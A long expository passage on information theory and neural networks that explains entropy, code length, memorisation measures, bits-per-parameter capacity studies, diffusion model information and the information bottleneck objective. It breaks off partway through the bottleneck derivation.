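# Compression and the information bottleneck as tests of whether a neural network has learned structure or memorised its data

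## Background: information, compression and memorised data

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the name of what the image shows. It calculates the output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled examples through the network and changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the labels. A successfully trained network has high accuracy on its training data, for either of two reasons. It may contain *learned structure*, which is information from its training data that also helps it predict new data from the same source, or *memorised data*, which is information about its particular training examples beyond what knowledge of their source would give.

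Researchers have often proposed compression, the discarding of information, as a way to tell learned structure from memorised data. A rule is usually far shorter than a list of its consequences, so a network that has found the rule should need less information than one that has stored the list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with addition modulo 5, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 4 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 5. Suppose training covers three of the 25 possible pairs. A lookup table with three entries and a program that computes the sum both give the right answers for those pairs. The program also gives the right answer, 1, for the unseen pair (2, 4), which is missing from the table. The difference in length grows quickly with the modulus. A complete table for addition modulo 97 has 9,409 entries and takes about 62,000 bits, while the rule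 is still one short operation.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a model can also compress by exploiting statistical accidents of one training sample. A network can also learn structure and memorise data at the same time. In an experiment from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), the training set of 6,144 images included 1,228 automobiles with random labels. A four-layer network learned features that helped it learn the general rule, and a linear classifier could recover the individual random labels from those same features. It therefore usually makes more sense to ask how much structure a network has learned and how much data it has memorised, which requires a unit of measurement.

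### Measuring information

The unit is the bit, and most of the definitions come from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The *entropy* of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about X before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair die has an entropy of $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47.

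*Mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The term $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. For example, let the input X be the roll of a fair die and the label Y be "odd" or "even". The label has one bit of entropy, and seeing the roll removes all of it, so $I(X;Y)$ is 1 bit.

*Conditional mutual information*, $I(X;Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$, is the information that Z gives about X to someone who already knows Y. Here X is the input, Y is the label, and Z is the network's *representation* of the input, the pattern of activity it produces at a hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The quantity is therefore the natural measure of what a network keeps about an input beyond the label. If Z copies the die roll, it adds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits to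 what the label gives, since the label alone leaves three rolls possible. If Z records only odd or even, it adds nothing. Both versions of Z predict the label perfectly. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, describe this as the difference between copying the essential information and extracting it.

A code assigns a string of bits to each possible message, and the *code length* of a message is the number of bits in its string. Grünwald and Vitányi give an example in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004) with four outcomes and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. This is a *prefix code*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a stream of bits without separators. If the outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the average code length is 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy of the source. A code with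 equal lengths needs 2 bits. Shannon proved that no prefix code can have an average length below the entropy, and that the best one comes within one bit of it.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts, a definition that doesn't involve probabilities. A string of a million zeros and the first million binary digits of π each need about 30 bits, mostly to state the length, plus a fixed overhead. A million coin flips almost certainly need about a million bits. Most strings are similarly hard to compress, since at most one in 1,024 has a program ten bits shorter than itself.

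Entropy describes a source of messages, while Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object, which is closer to what one wants for a single trained network. A source that emits one of two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is an enormous string with no pattern in it. Unfortunately, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language up to an additive constant. In practice, researchers measure the length of an object under a particular code, and there may always be another code that gives a shorter length.

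### Why a good predictor is a short code

A predictor that gives an outcome probability p yields a code that uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for that outcome, and a code that uses $\ell$ bits for an outcome corresponds to a prediction that gives it probability $2^{-\ell}$. Encoding a label to which a network gives probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit. It takes 0.0145 bits at probability 0.99 and 6.64 bits at 0.01, so confident mistakes add many bits to the code. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys how far this correspondence between codes and predictions extends.

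Arithmetic coding is the standard way to turn predictions into a code. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, divides that piece for the next symbol, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the letter A narrows the interval to [0, 0.45) and the letter I after it narrows it to [0.09, 0.36). The final width is the product of the probabilities predicted for the symbols that occurred, and it takes about $\log_2(1/w)$ bits to specify a number inside an interval of width $w$. This code length is the *log loss* summed over the data, which standard training of language models minimises, so in this sense training is a search for a short code for the training data.

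The receiver needs the model as well as the compressed data. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its size, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip, an ordinary compression program. But including Chinchilla's weights, at two bytes each, brings the total to 14,008 percent of the original size. Random data did not compress at all, with or without the weights. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so the 8.3 percent could reflect some memorised text as well as knowledge of English.

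Code length can separate generalisation from memorisation if the source of the data is fully known. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses strings of six tokens (the units, such as words, that a language model handles) from a vocabulary of 60. A string takes $6 \log_2 60 = 35.44$ bits to encode if every token is treated as equally likely, and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the source but no memory of which strings appeared in training. Generalisation can therefore save at most 14.51 bits, and any further saving on a training string must come from information about that string.

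### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration that training accuracy cannot show whether an image classifier has learned structure or memorised its data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained the same standard networks on true labels and on random labels, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They switched off the usual techniques against overfitting. A version of the Inception network reached 100 percent training accuracy in both cases. On new images it scored 85.75 percent after training on true labels and 9.78 percent, which is chance level, after training on random ones. Training on random labels used the same settings and took longer only by a small constant factor. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95.20 percent of a million random labels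 from 1,000 categories.

A random choice among ten classes takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits to record, so random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take about 166,000 bits, and no rule can shorten that record. The Inception network had 1,649,402 weights, about ten for every bit of the labels.

What does separate the two networks is the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data:

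$$\text{gap} = L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is its expected loss on new examples from the source, and $L_S$ is its average loss on the training set S. Measured in accuracy, the gap was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A small gap doesn't make a model good, since a model that guesses at random on both training and new examples has no gap. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that if noise makes even the best possible classifier err on a fraction q of cases, any model that fits its training data perfectly has a gap of at least q, however large the training set.

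A network trained on random labels does more than store its data. It also learns something about the images, even though the labels have no pattern to learn. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the weights of such networks line up with the main directions in which the images vary. This alignment can help when the network later trains on new images with real labels.

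### Why shortness might be evidence

Goldberg and colleagues state the classical principle, a form of Occam's razor: a short hypothesis that fits the observed labels is unlikely to generalise poorly. The argument is a matter of counting. Fix a prefix code for hypotheses before looking at the data. At most $2^k$ hypotheses have codewords of k bits or fewer. A hypothesis with a true error rate above ε has a chance of less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of getting all n training examples right by luck. So the probability that any bad hypothesis this short fits the data is at most

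$$2^k (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 1,000 bits, 20,000 examples and an error rate of 5 percent, the bound is roughly $2^{-480}$. For a network that needs 166,000 bits to fit 50,000 random labels, the bound is above 1 for any ε below 90 percent, so it rules out none of those error rates. Guessing among ten classes gives a 90 percent error rate, which is about what Zhang and colleagues observed.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that guarantees like this one come from the small number of candidates, fixed in advance, and not, as is commonly thought, from the simplicity of the model that training selects. The same guarantee holds for an equally small set made up entirely of complicated models. Whether a hypothesis has a short description also depends on the code. Nor is the number of parameters a reliable measure of simplicity. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter α, yet for any number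 of points there is some set of that size which these curves can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation in the way the classical theorems do for classes of models. This seems right, and it implies that calling a network compressed means little unless one specifies the code, which must be one that could have been chosen before training. Whether such codes favour the regularities in real data is an empirical question.

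### Three things one can compress

"Compression" also refers to different objects in different parts of the literature, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, emphasise.

- The representation of one input is compressed when Z holds few bits about X, which researchers usually measure as $I(X;Z)$.
- The weights are compressed when a short code suffices to transmit W, or when $I(S;W)$, the information that the weights hold about the training set, is small.
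- The data are compressed given the model when the bits for the model plus the bits for the labels under its predictions come to less than the labels would cost alone.

Results about one of these do not automatically apply to another. A network that has memorised random CIFAR-10 labels could reduce each training image to a 3.32-bit class label at its last layer, while its weights hold about 166,000 bits about the training set. The network would therefore look highly compressed if only its representation were measured.

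The measures also differ in how well they rank networks by generalisation gap in loss. Yang and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10 networks and found a rank correlation of 0.85 for the estimated information between inputs and representations (averaged over layers), 0.47 for the estimated information in the weights, and 0.88 for a measure based on the number of bits needed to encode the training labels. They attribute the low correlation for the weights at least partly to the difficulty of estimating information in so many dimensions, so it may reflect the quality of the estimator more than the information in the weights.

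### What "durable" can mean

People who hope that compression reveals real structure often also expect that structure to be durable. This can mean that the network behaves the same after someone deletes a share of its weights, that the structure survives further training on other data, or that it recurs in networks trained on other samples from the same source.

Information in a network can have one of these properties without another. Random labels stored redundantly might survive when many weights are deleted, but a network trained on a fresh draw of labels would not contain them. A genuine regularity might recur in every network trained on the source and still be lost after a few rounds of training on an unrelated task. Recurrence is the closest of these properties to the definition of learned structure, because whatever helps to predict new data from a source should also leave traces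 in other samples from it.

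## What counts as memorised data, and how many bits of it models hold

Nobody can write down the true source of ordinary text, so measuring how much a language model has memorised requires a workable substitute for what knowledge of that source would give. Researchers have proposed several definitions of memorisation, and the four below each give a different set of results for three simple examples. The first is a famous poem that occurs thousands of times in the training data and that the model can recite. The second is the calculation 2^100, whose 31-digit answer the model gets right. The third is the seven-digit phone number of a small museum, which occurs in only one training document.

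### Extraction

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string *extractable with k tokens of context* if it directly follows a k-token passage in the training data and the model, given that passage and choosing the most probable token at each step, outputs exactly that string. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

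Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, on passages from their training data, an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. The models had to reproduce the last 50 tokens of each passage, or about 25 words. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages they reproduced by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. These percentages come from a sample with far more repeated text than the Pile as a whole. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model has memorised at least 1 percent of the full Pile.

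The recited poem clearly counts as memorised under this definition, but the museum's phone number might not, even if much of it is in the weights. Suppose the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.4, up from 0.1 for a blind guess, but gives one wrong digit a slightly higher probability each time. It then holds 14 of the number's 23 bits but still outputs the wrong number.

A definition of memorisation based only on output can count text that a model has not memorised. If the training data contain the line "2^100 = 1267650600228229401496703205376", a model that completes it meets the definition, but a model that can multiply would give the same answer without having seen the line. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *How much do language models memorize?* to argue that output alone does not prove memorisation. A model can also reproduce a text because the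 user included it in the prompt and asked the model to repeat it.

How often this matters depends on the text. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data from GPT-Neo. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. So most of what they extracted from GPT-Neo depended on its training data.

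In a more direct test, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*) trained a model, collected the 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete from the first, deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them. When a stricter filter also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent. Some of the sequences that could still be completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were easy to predict, such as counting. The researchers also made a model complete a text that was absent from its training data by fine-tuning it on specially built data that shared no long run of tokens with that text. A claim that a model was trained on a text therefore needs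 to specify what counts as a match, including whether near-duplicates and fragments do.

Extraction remains good evidence of memorisation when a passage is long and hard to guess. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a 2026 article on copyright, treats extraction as a symptom of training data encoded in the weights, which seems right for such passages. The article also notes that a model is not literally arranged like a database. Failure to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorised it, since a longer prompt might have worked.

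Another behavioural test changes the prompt slightly and measures how quickly performance falls. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) show that OpenAI's GPT-4o got abruptly worse at completing a Shakespeare poem once the prompt contained small errors, but only gradually worse at completing a recent BBC text that it could not have seen. However, they note that high sensitivity can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge to handle the changed version. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model might know a poem so well that it recognises a garbled version.

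### Leaving an example out

A cleaner comparison is between models that saw an example and models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training example x as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here A is the training procedure, A(S) is the model it produces from the training set S, and M is the model's performance on x, measured as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. The two averages are taken over random training sets, one over those that include x and the other over those that don't.

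Retraining a model for every example would take far too much computation. Instead, 400 models were trained for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training set of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. An old news bulletin in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that weren't. Formulaic reports on stock options, which differ only in company names and prices, scored about 0.036.

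The museum's phone number would score highly under this definition, if the model learned it at all. The 2^100 calculation would score about zero for any model that can multiply. The poem would also score about zero, even if every word of it is in the weights, because leaving out one copy among thousands makes almost no difference. Leaving out all the copies together would give a high score, so the score depends on what counts as a single example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues wanted widely repeated text to score low, because they aimed to separate isolated details from common knowledge, but this makes the score unsuitable for measuring the total amount of stored text. The score is also an average over many training runs, so it describes a training procedure more than any particular network.

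### Information about the sample, given its source

The closest formal match to the definition of memorised data comes from learning theory. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) imagines an informed observer who knows the data source P completely but has not seen the sample. The amount memorised is what the trained model would add to that observer's knowledge of the sample:

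$$I(S; W \mid P)$$

where S is the training set and W the weights. The 2^100 calculation adds nothing, because the observer knows that this source gives correct answers to sums. The poem adds very little, because the source produces it often and any large sample will contain it.

If other documents from the source would also give the museum's phone number correctly, an observer who knows the source already knows the number, so it counts as learned structure, however rarely it appears. The memorised part would be whatever is specific to the one document in the sample, such as a misprint or the exact wording, and the fact that this document was in the sample. Neither extraction nor counterfactual memorisation makes this distinction.

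The paper uses the definition to prove that, on some tasks, every accurate learner must memorise. The definition is much less useful for measuring a real model, because it requires knowing the true source and averaging over possible training sets. It also covers only whether the information is present, and the paper leaves open whether anyone with limited computing power could recover the data.

### Unintended memorisation and the choice of reference

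Morris and colleagues adapt this idea to a single model and a single text. They replace the true source with a reference model r, and average information with Kolmogorov complexity K. The *unintended memorisation* of a text x by a trained model h is

$$\text{mem}_U(x) = K(x \mid r) - K(x \mid r, h)$$

Unintended memorisation is the number of bits by which the trained model $h$ shortens the description of $x$ for someone who already has the reference. The total memorisation is $K(x) - K(x \mid h)$, and Morris and colleagues use "generalisation" for the total minus the unintended part.

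Since no program can compute K, they estimate it from the code lengths that follow from $p_h(x)$ and $p_r(x)$, the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to x. For someone with both models, they use whichever of the two gives the shorter code. The estimate then becomes

$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_h(x)}{p_r(x)}\right)$$

The result depends heavily on the reference. A reference that cannot multiply has to treat the 31 digits of 2^100 as random, so it needs about 103 bits to encode them. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1, its unintended memorisation is therefore about 103 bits. Measured against a reference that can multiply, the same model's unintended memorisation is zero. For the poem, the result is zero if the reference can predict the text and several hundred bits otherwise. For the phone number, it is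 about 23 bits unless the reference was also trained on the document.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) states the general problem that if a model gives a text a higher probability than the reference model does, it may have been trained on that text, have learned reusable structure better, or both. A good reference model should therefore contain all the information about the source and none about the sample. Nobody has such a model for English, but one is easy to construct for artificial data.

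### How many bits fit into a parameter

Morris and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of random tokens, the simplest artificial source. The best possible prediction for an unseen string gives every token equal probability, so the reference is exact, and any saving on a training string must come from information the model holds about that string. They increased the number of strings until the total saving stopped growing, and took that total as the model's capacity.

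The capacity was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits for each. It was 3.51 bits when the models used the 16-bit number format bfloat16 and 3.83 with the 32-bit format float32, so doubling the size of each number raised the capacity by only 9 percent. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes of incompressible data. In the random-label experiment of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, the Inception network needed to store only about 0.1 bits per weight to fit the CIFAR-10 labels. This is far below 3.6 bits, so the network's success is hardly surprising, though the rate for image networks may differ.

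Several groups have since measured capacity in other settings. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string experiment on pretrained models, both by training all the weights and by training only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to attach random labels to short equations.

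| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings, training from scratch | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token strings, training all weights of a small pretrained model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token strings, LoRA adapters on the same model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, every one recalled correctly | 2.04 to 2.19 |
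| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Training length explains part of the spread. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. Basareh and colleagues cite a similar effect in work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on made-up biographies, where models stored about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and 2 bits after 1,000 times. These figures are best read as lower limits on what the networks could hold.

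How much a parameter stores also depends on where it is in the network. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters each. Those attached to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those attached to the attention layers, which move information between positions, stored 2.03. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights initially stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen network could not give any token a probability above about 2 percent. With one extra trainable number to scale the network's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a pretrained network, so pretraining did not add capacity for arbitrary data.

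Basareh and colleagues make the most serious criticism of the earlier capacity studies. They argue that these studies tuned too few training settings and trained too briefly, which made transformers look worse at storing facts than they are. With a fixed number of training steps, for instance, a model sees each example less often as the dataset grows. In their own experiments, they trained on every fact at every step, for up to 40,000 steps, and used an automated search to choose the settings. The width of the smallest network that could store the facts then grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, 4,617 parameters were enough, not counting the embedding table, which stores a vector for every entity and relation.

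The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, or some 150 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which is far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which made up 99 percent of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found a rate that levelled off just above 2 bits. Their result changes where facts appear to be stored, but is still consistent with a roughly constant capacity per parameter. Their figure may be lower partly because their test was stricter, since a model that recalled nearly all of a larger set would count as a failure.

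*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, summarises earlier results as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A size estimate based on that range alone would be uncertain by a factor of two, even before accounting for training length.

Capacity is also only an upper limit, and how much of it a model fills with its training examples depends on the training objective. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training data for a task and trained the same adapter with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the adapter stored 92 percent of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60 percent of the bits of eight-digit ones. It stored none under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards good answers among those the model itself produces, because the model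 rarely or never produced a secret by chance. On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO at the same accuracy.

### From random strings to text

Real text has patterns, so a model can compress it without memorising anything. Morris and colleagues trained models of various sizes on sets of short, deduplicated text passages, using a larger model trained on the full data distribution as the reference. With small training sets, unintended memorisation rose as they added data, much as it had with random strings. Once the models' capacity was full, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to predict new text better.

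The test loss showed *double descent*, a pattern in which performance on new data gets worse and then improves again as the model or the dataset grows. The improvement began at about the point where the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, which makes it generalise, but the experiment doesn't establish this explanation.

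Part of the fall in unintended memorisation comes from how it was measured. When the larger reference model predicts a passage better than the trained model, the estimate for that passage is zero, whatever the trained model has stored about it. As the training set grows, a small model has less capacity for each passage, so more of the estimates are zero.

Models also do not always have to fill their capacity before they generalise. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, which follows a simple rule. Models whose estimated capacity far exceeded what they needed to memorise the training set still generalised immediately. Only still larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. The original abstract of Morris and colleagues described the turning point in their own experiments as the start of "grokking". The abstract of the 2026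 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter but omits the word "grokking".

Morris and colleagues also measured extraction on the same models. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training passage from its first half. Models trained on large sets could still complete some, but at almost the same rate as passages they had never seen. So with enough deduplicated data, successful extraction of typical passages was entirely due to generalisation.

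Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. The standard method uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower for texts it has seen. Morris and colleagues also found that the method's success depends on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the dataset. Their fitted curve implies that for modern language models, which train on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, the method should do no better than chance on an average passage. This doesn't protect unusual or heavily repeated passages, which are the ones Carlini and colleagues could extract.

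### A grammar with a known source

In an artificial language, a model can both generalise and memorise, and the code length achievable by generalising alone is known exactly. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* uses a grammar with six categories of ten tokens each. Every string has one token from each of the categories A to E, in that order, and one from category U at either the beginning or the end. This makes two million equally likely strings, so a model with perfect knowledge of the grammar needs 20.93 bits per string. Any further saving is specific to the training examples.

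The training set contained 50,000 of the 100,000 possible A-to-E sequences, each combined with every possible U token in both positions. The researchers trained three small transformers for a million steps. Early on, all three saved about the same number of bits on training and unseen strings, approaching 14.51. The smallest model stayed there, but in the two larger models the savings on training strings later rose above 14.51 bits while those on unseen strings shrank. By the end, the largest model gave almost every tested training string a higher probability than the unseen ones.

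These models generalised first and memorised later. The paper presents this as evidence against Morris and colleagues, whose results it reads as showing that models start to generalise only after their capacity is full. But Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while the grammar study followed each model through training on one dataset. A model could well learn the general rule first and then memorise, if it has enough training time and capacity.

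A rough calculation supports this. It takes about 100,000 bits to record which half of the A-to-E sequences the training set used. The three models have roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 210,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter they could hold about 7,000, 110,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest model, which never memorised, lacks room for the list. The middle one has barely enough, and the largest, which memorised most, has plenty. The capacity figure from random strings thus predicts fairly well which of these models would memorise, though it does not predict when.

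The grammar also shows that adding up saved bits can give a total larger than the information a model has stored. A model that had stored exactly which strings were in the training set would save one bit more per training string than the grammar alone allows, because it could rule out half of the two million possible strings. Over a million training strings this comes to a million bits, ten times the number needed to record the list, because 20 strings share each A-to-E sequence and one stored fact shortens the code for all of them. This cannot happen with independent random strings, so totals are meaningful there. In real text, documents overlap, so the sum of unintended memorisation over a dataset can overstate how much a model has stored.

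Memorisation also damaged what the larger models had learned. In a second experiment with a simpler grammar, the researchers gave the models artificial tokens whose vectors lay between the centres of two categories. Early in training, the models treated each artificial token like the category it was closer to. After very long training, the largest model failed to do this even for a vector at the exact centre of a category, although it still gave fairly high probability to the right continuations of real tokens.

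### What a generated image reveals about the training set

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, allow a different kind of measurement. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, train several models on separate samples from one source. They then measure how much a generated image reveals about which of the models produced it. They call this *model information* and write it as

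$$I(\Phi; \hat{X})$$

where Φ is the trained model and $\hat{X}$ is an image it generates. If the models copy their training images, a single image gives away its origin. If they have all learned the same distribution, it reveals almost nothing. This is the recurrence test for learned structure in reverse, since it measures what does not recur in models trained on other samples. It is a quantity per generated image and not a count of the bits in the weights, so one cannot compare it with the 3.6 bits per parameter.

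Mutual information between such large objects is normally very hard to estimate. Pai and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing how the different models would remove noise from the same noisy image. The more a model's correction differs from a weighted average of the models' corrections, the more information its images contain about that model. Four models for each combination of model size and dataset size were enough. On a test with smaller images, four models gave almost the same estimates as ten.

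They derived the form of their scaling law from a simplified case with an exact solution. Suppose the data vary independently in d directions and the model learns only how much they vary in each direction. With fewer than d training examples, the sample shows no variation at all in some directions, so the model reproduces features of its particular sample. With N examples and N well above d, model information falls roughly as

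$$\frac{d^2}{4N}$$

Real images have some features that a model can memorise more easily than others, so the actual transition is gradual.

On ImageNet, with models of 6.7 to 83 million parameters and training sets of 10 to 100,000 images, model information stayed near its maximum for small training sets and dropped around a critical size that was larger for larger models. It then declined towards a floor in inverse proportion to training set size. The floor is above zero because models trained on the same data still differ depending on their random starting points. A separate check for copied images agreed with the measure. Nearly all generated images were copies when the training set was small, about half were copies when it was a quarter of the critical size, and none were when it was just above the critical size.

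Just after the models stopped copying, they produced new but blurred images, and the standard quality score got worse before it recovered. This resembles the double descent that Morris and colleagues found in text. In the simplified case, it occurs where the number of examples equals the number of directions.

The law also held outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Pai and colleagues fitted it to the three smaller model sizes and then trained the largest on 250,000 images. Model information came within 7 percent of the prediction and the quality score within 15 percent, and none of the generated images were copies, as predicted. But low model information doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate. Pai and colleagues split the models' error into the spread between them and the error they have in common, and model information reflects only the spread. Models that all make the same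 mistake, perhaps because they share an architecture, would look as though they had learned the source.

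## The information bottleneck: keeping only what predicts the label

The measures in the previous section count what a model holds about its training examples. The information bottleneck concerns the representation Z of a single input and gives an exact criterion for what Z should keep and discard. It builds on an older idea from statistics.

### Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

A representation Z is *sufficient* for the label Y if it predicts Y as well as the input X does, so that $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$. In the earlier example of a die roll labelled "odd" or "even", the full roll and its parity are both sufficient. The parity is also *minimal*, meaning one can compute it from any other sufficient representation.

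The minimal sufficient statistic merges two inputs exactly when they give every label the same probability. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, calculates how much unnecessary information a representation carries if it keeps such inputs separate. Averaging the encoder (the part of a network that maps an input to Z) over inputs with the same label probabilities leaves $I(Z;Y)$ unchanged and lowers $I(X;Z)$ by exactly the information that Z held about the differences between those inputs. For example, if an input consists of one relevant bit and d irrelevant coin flips, copying the flips into Z adds d bits to $I(X;Z)$ without improving the prediction.

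Exact sufficiency is often too strict. For example, suppose four inputs are equally likely, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. These probabilities all differ, so a sufficient representation must keep all four inputs apart. This takes 2 bits, even though the input holds only 0.405 bits of information about the label. Merging 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.1 halves $I(X;Z)$ to 1 bit and keeps 0.390 of the 0.405 bits. Merging 0.9 with 0.1 and 0.8 with 0.2 also reduces $I(X;Z)$ to 1 bit, but keeps no information about the label, because the label is then 1 half of the time in both pairs.

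### The objective and its solution

To find the good mergers, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed choosing the encoder $p(z \mid x)$ that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

β is the largest number of extra bits about the input worth keeping to gain one more bit about the label. In the example, merging the inputs in pairs is better than keeping all four apart until β reaches about 70, because keeping them apart adds only 0.014 bits about the label but requires one more bit about the input.

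Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe the information bottleneck as relaxing the minimal sufficient statistic in two ways: the representation Z may lose some information about the label, and the encoder may be random. They also note that Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied essentially the same problem in 1975 for a different purpose. The 1999 paper added an account of relevance. Shannon's theory of lossy compression requires the user to specify how bad each possible distortion of the input is, whereas in the bottleneck the label determines this.

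To derive the optimal encoder, one differentiates the objective with respect to each $p(z \mid x)$, under the constraint that the probabilities for each x sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z)} = \beta \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ doesn't depend on z. The sum is equal to another term that depends only on x, minus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

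$$D\big[p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)\big] = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

This is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode the label of x using predictions made from z. The optimal encoder must therefore satisfy three equations at once:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)}{N(x,\beta)}\; 2^{-\beta D[p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)]}$$

$$p(z) = \sum_x p(x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

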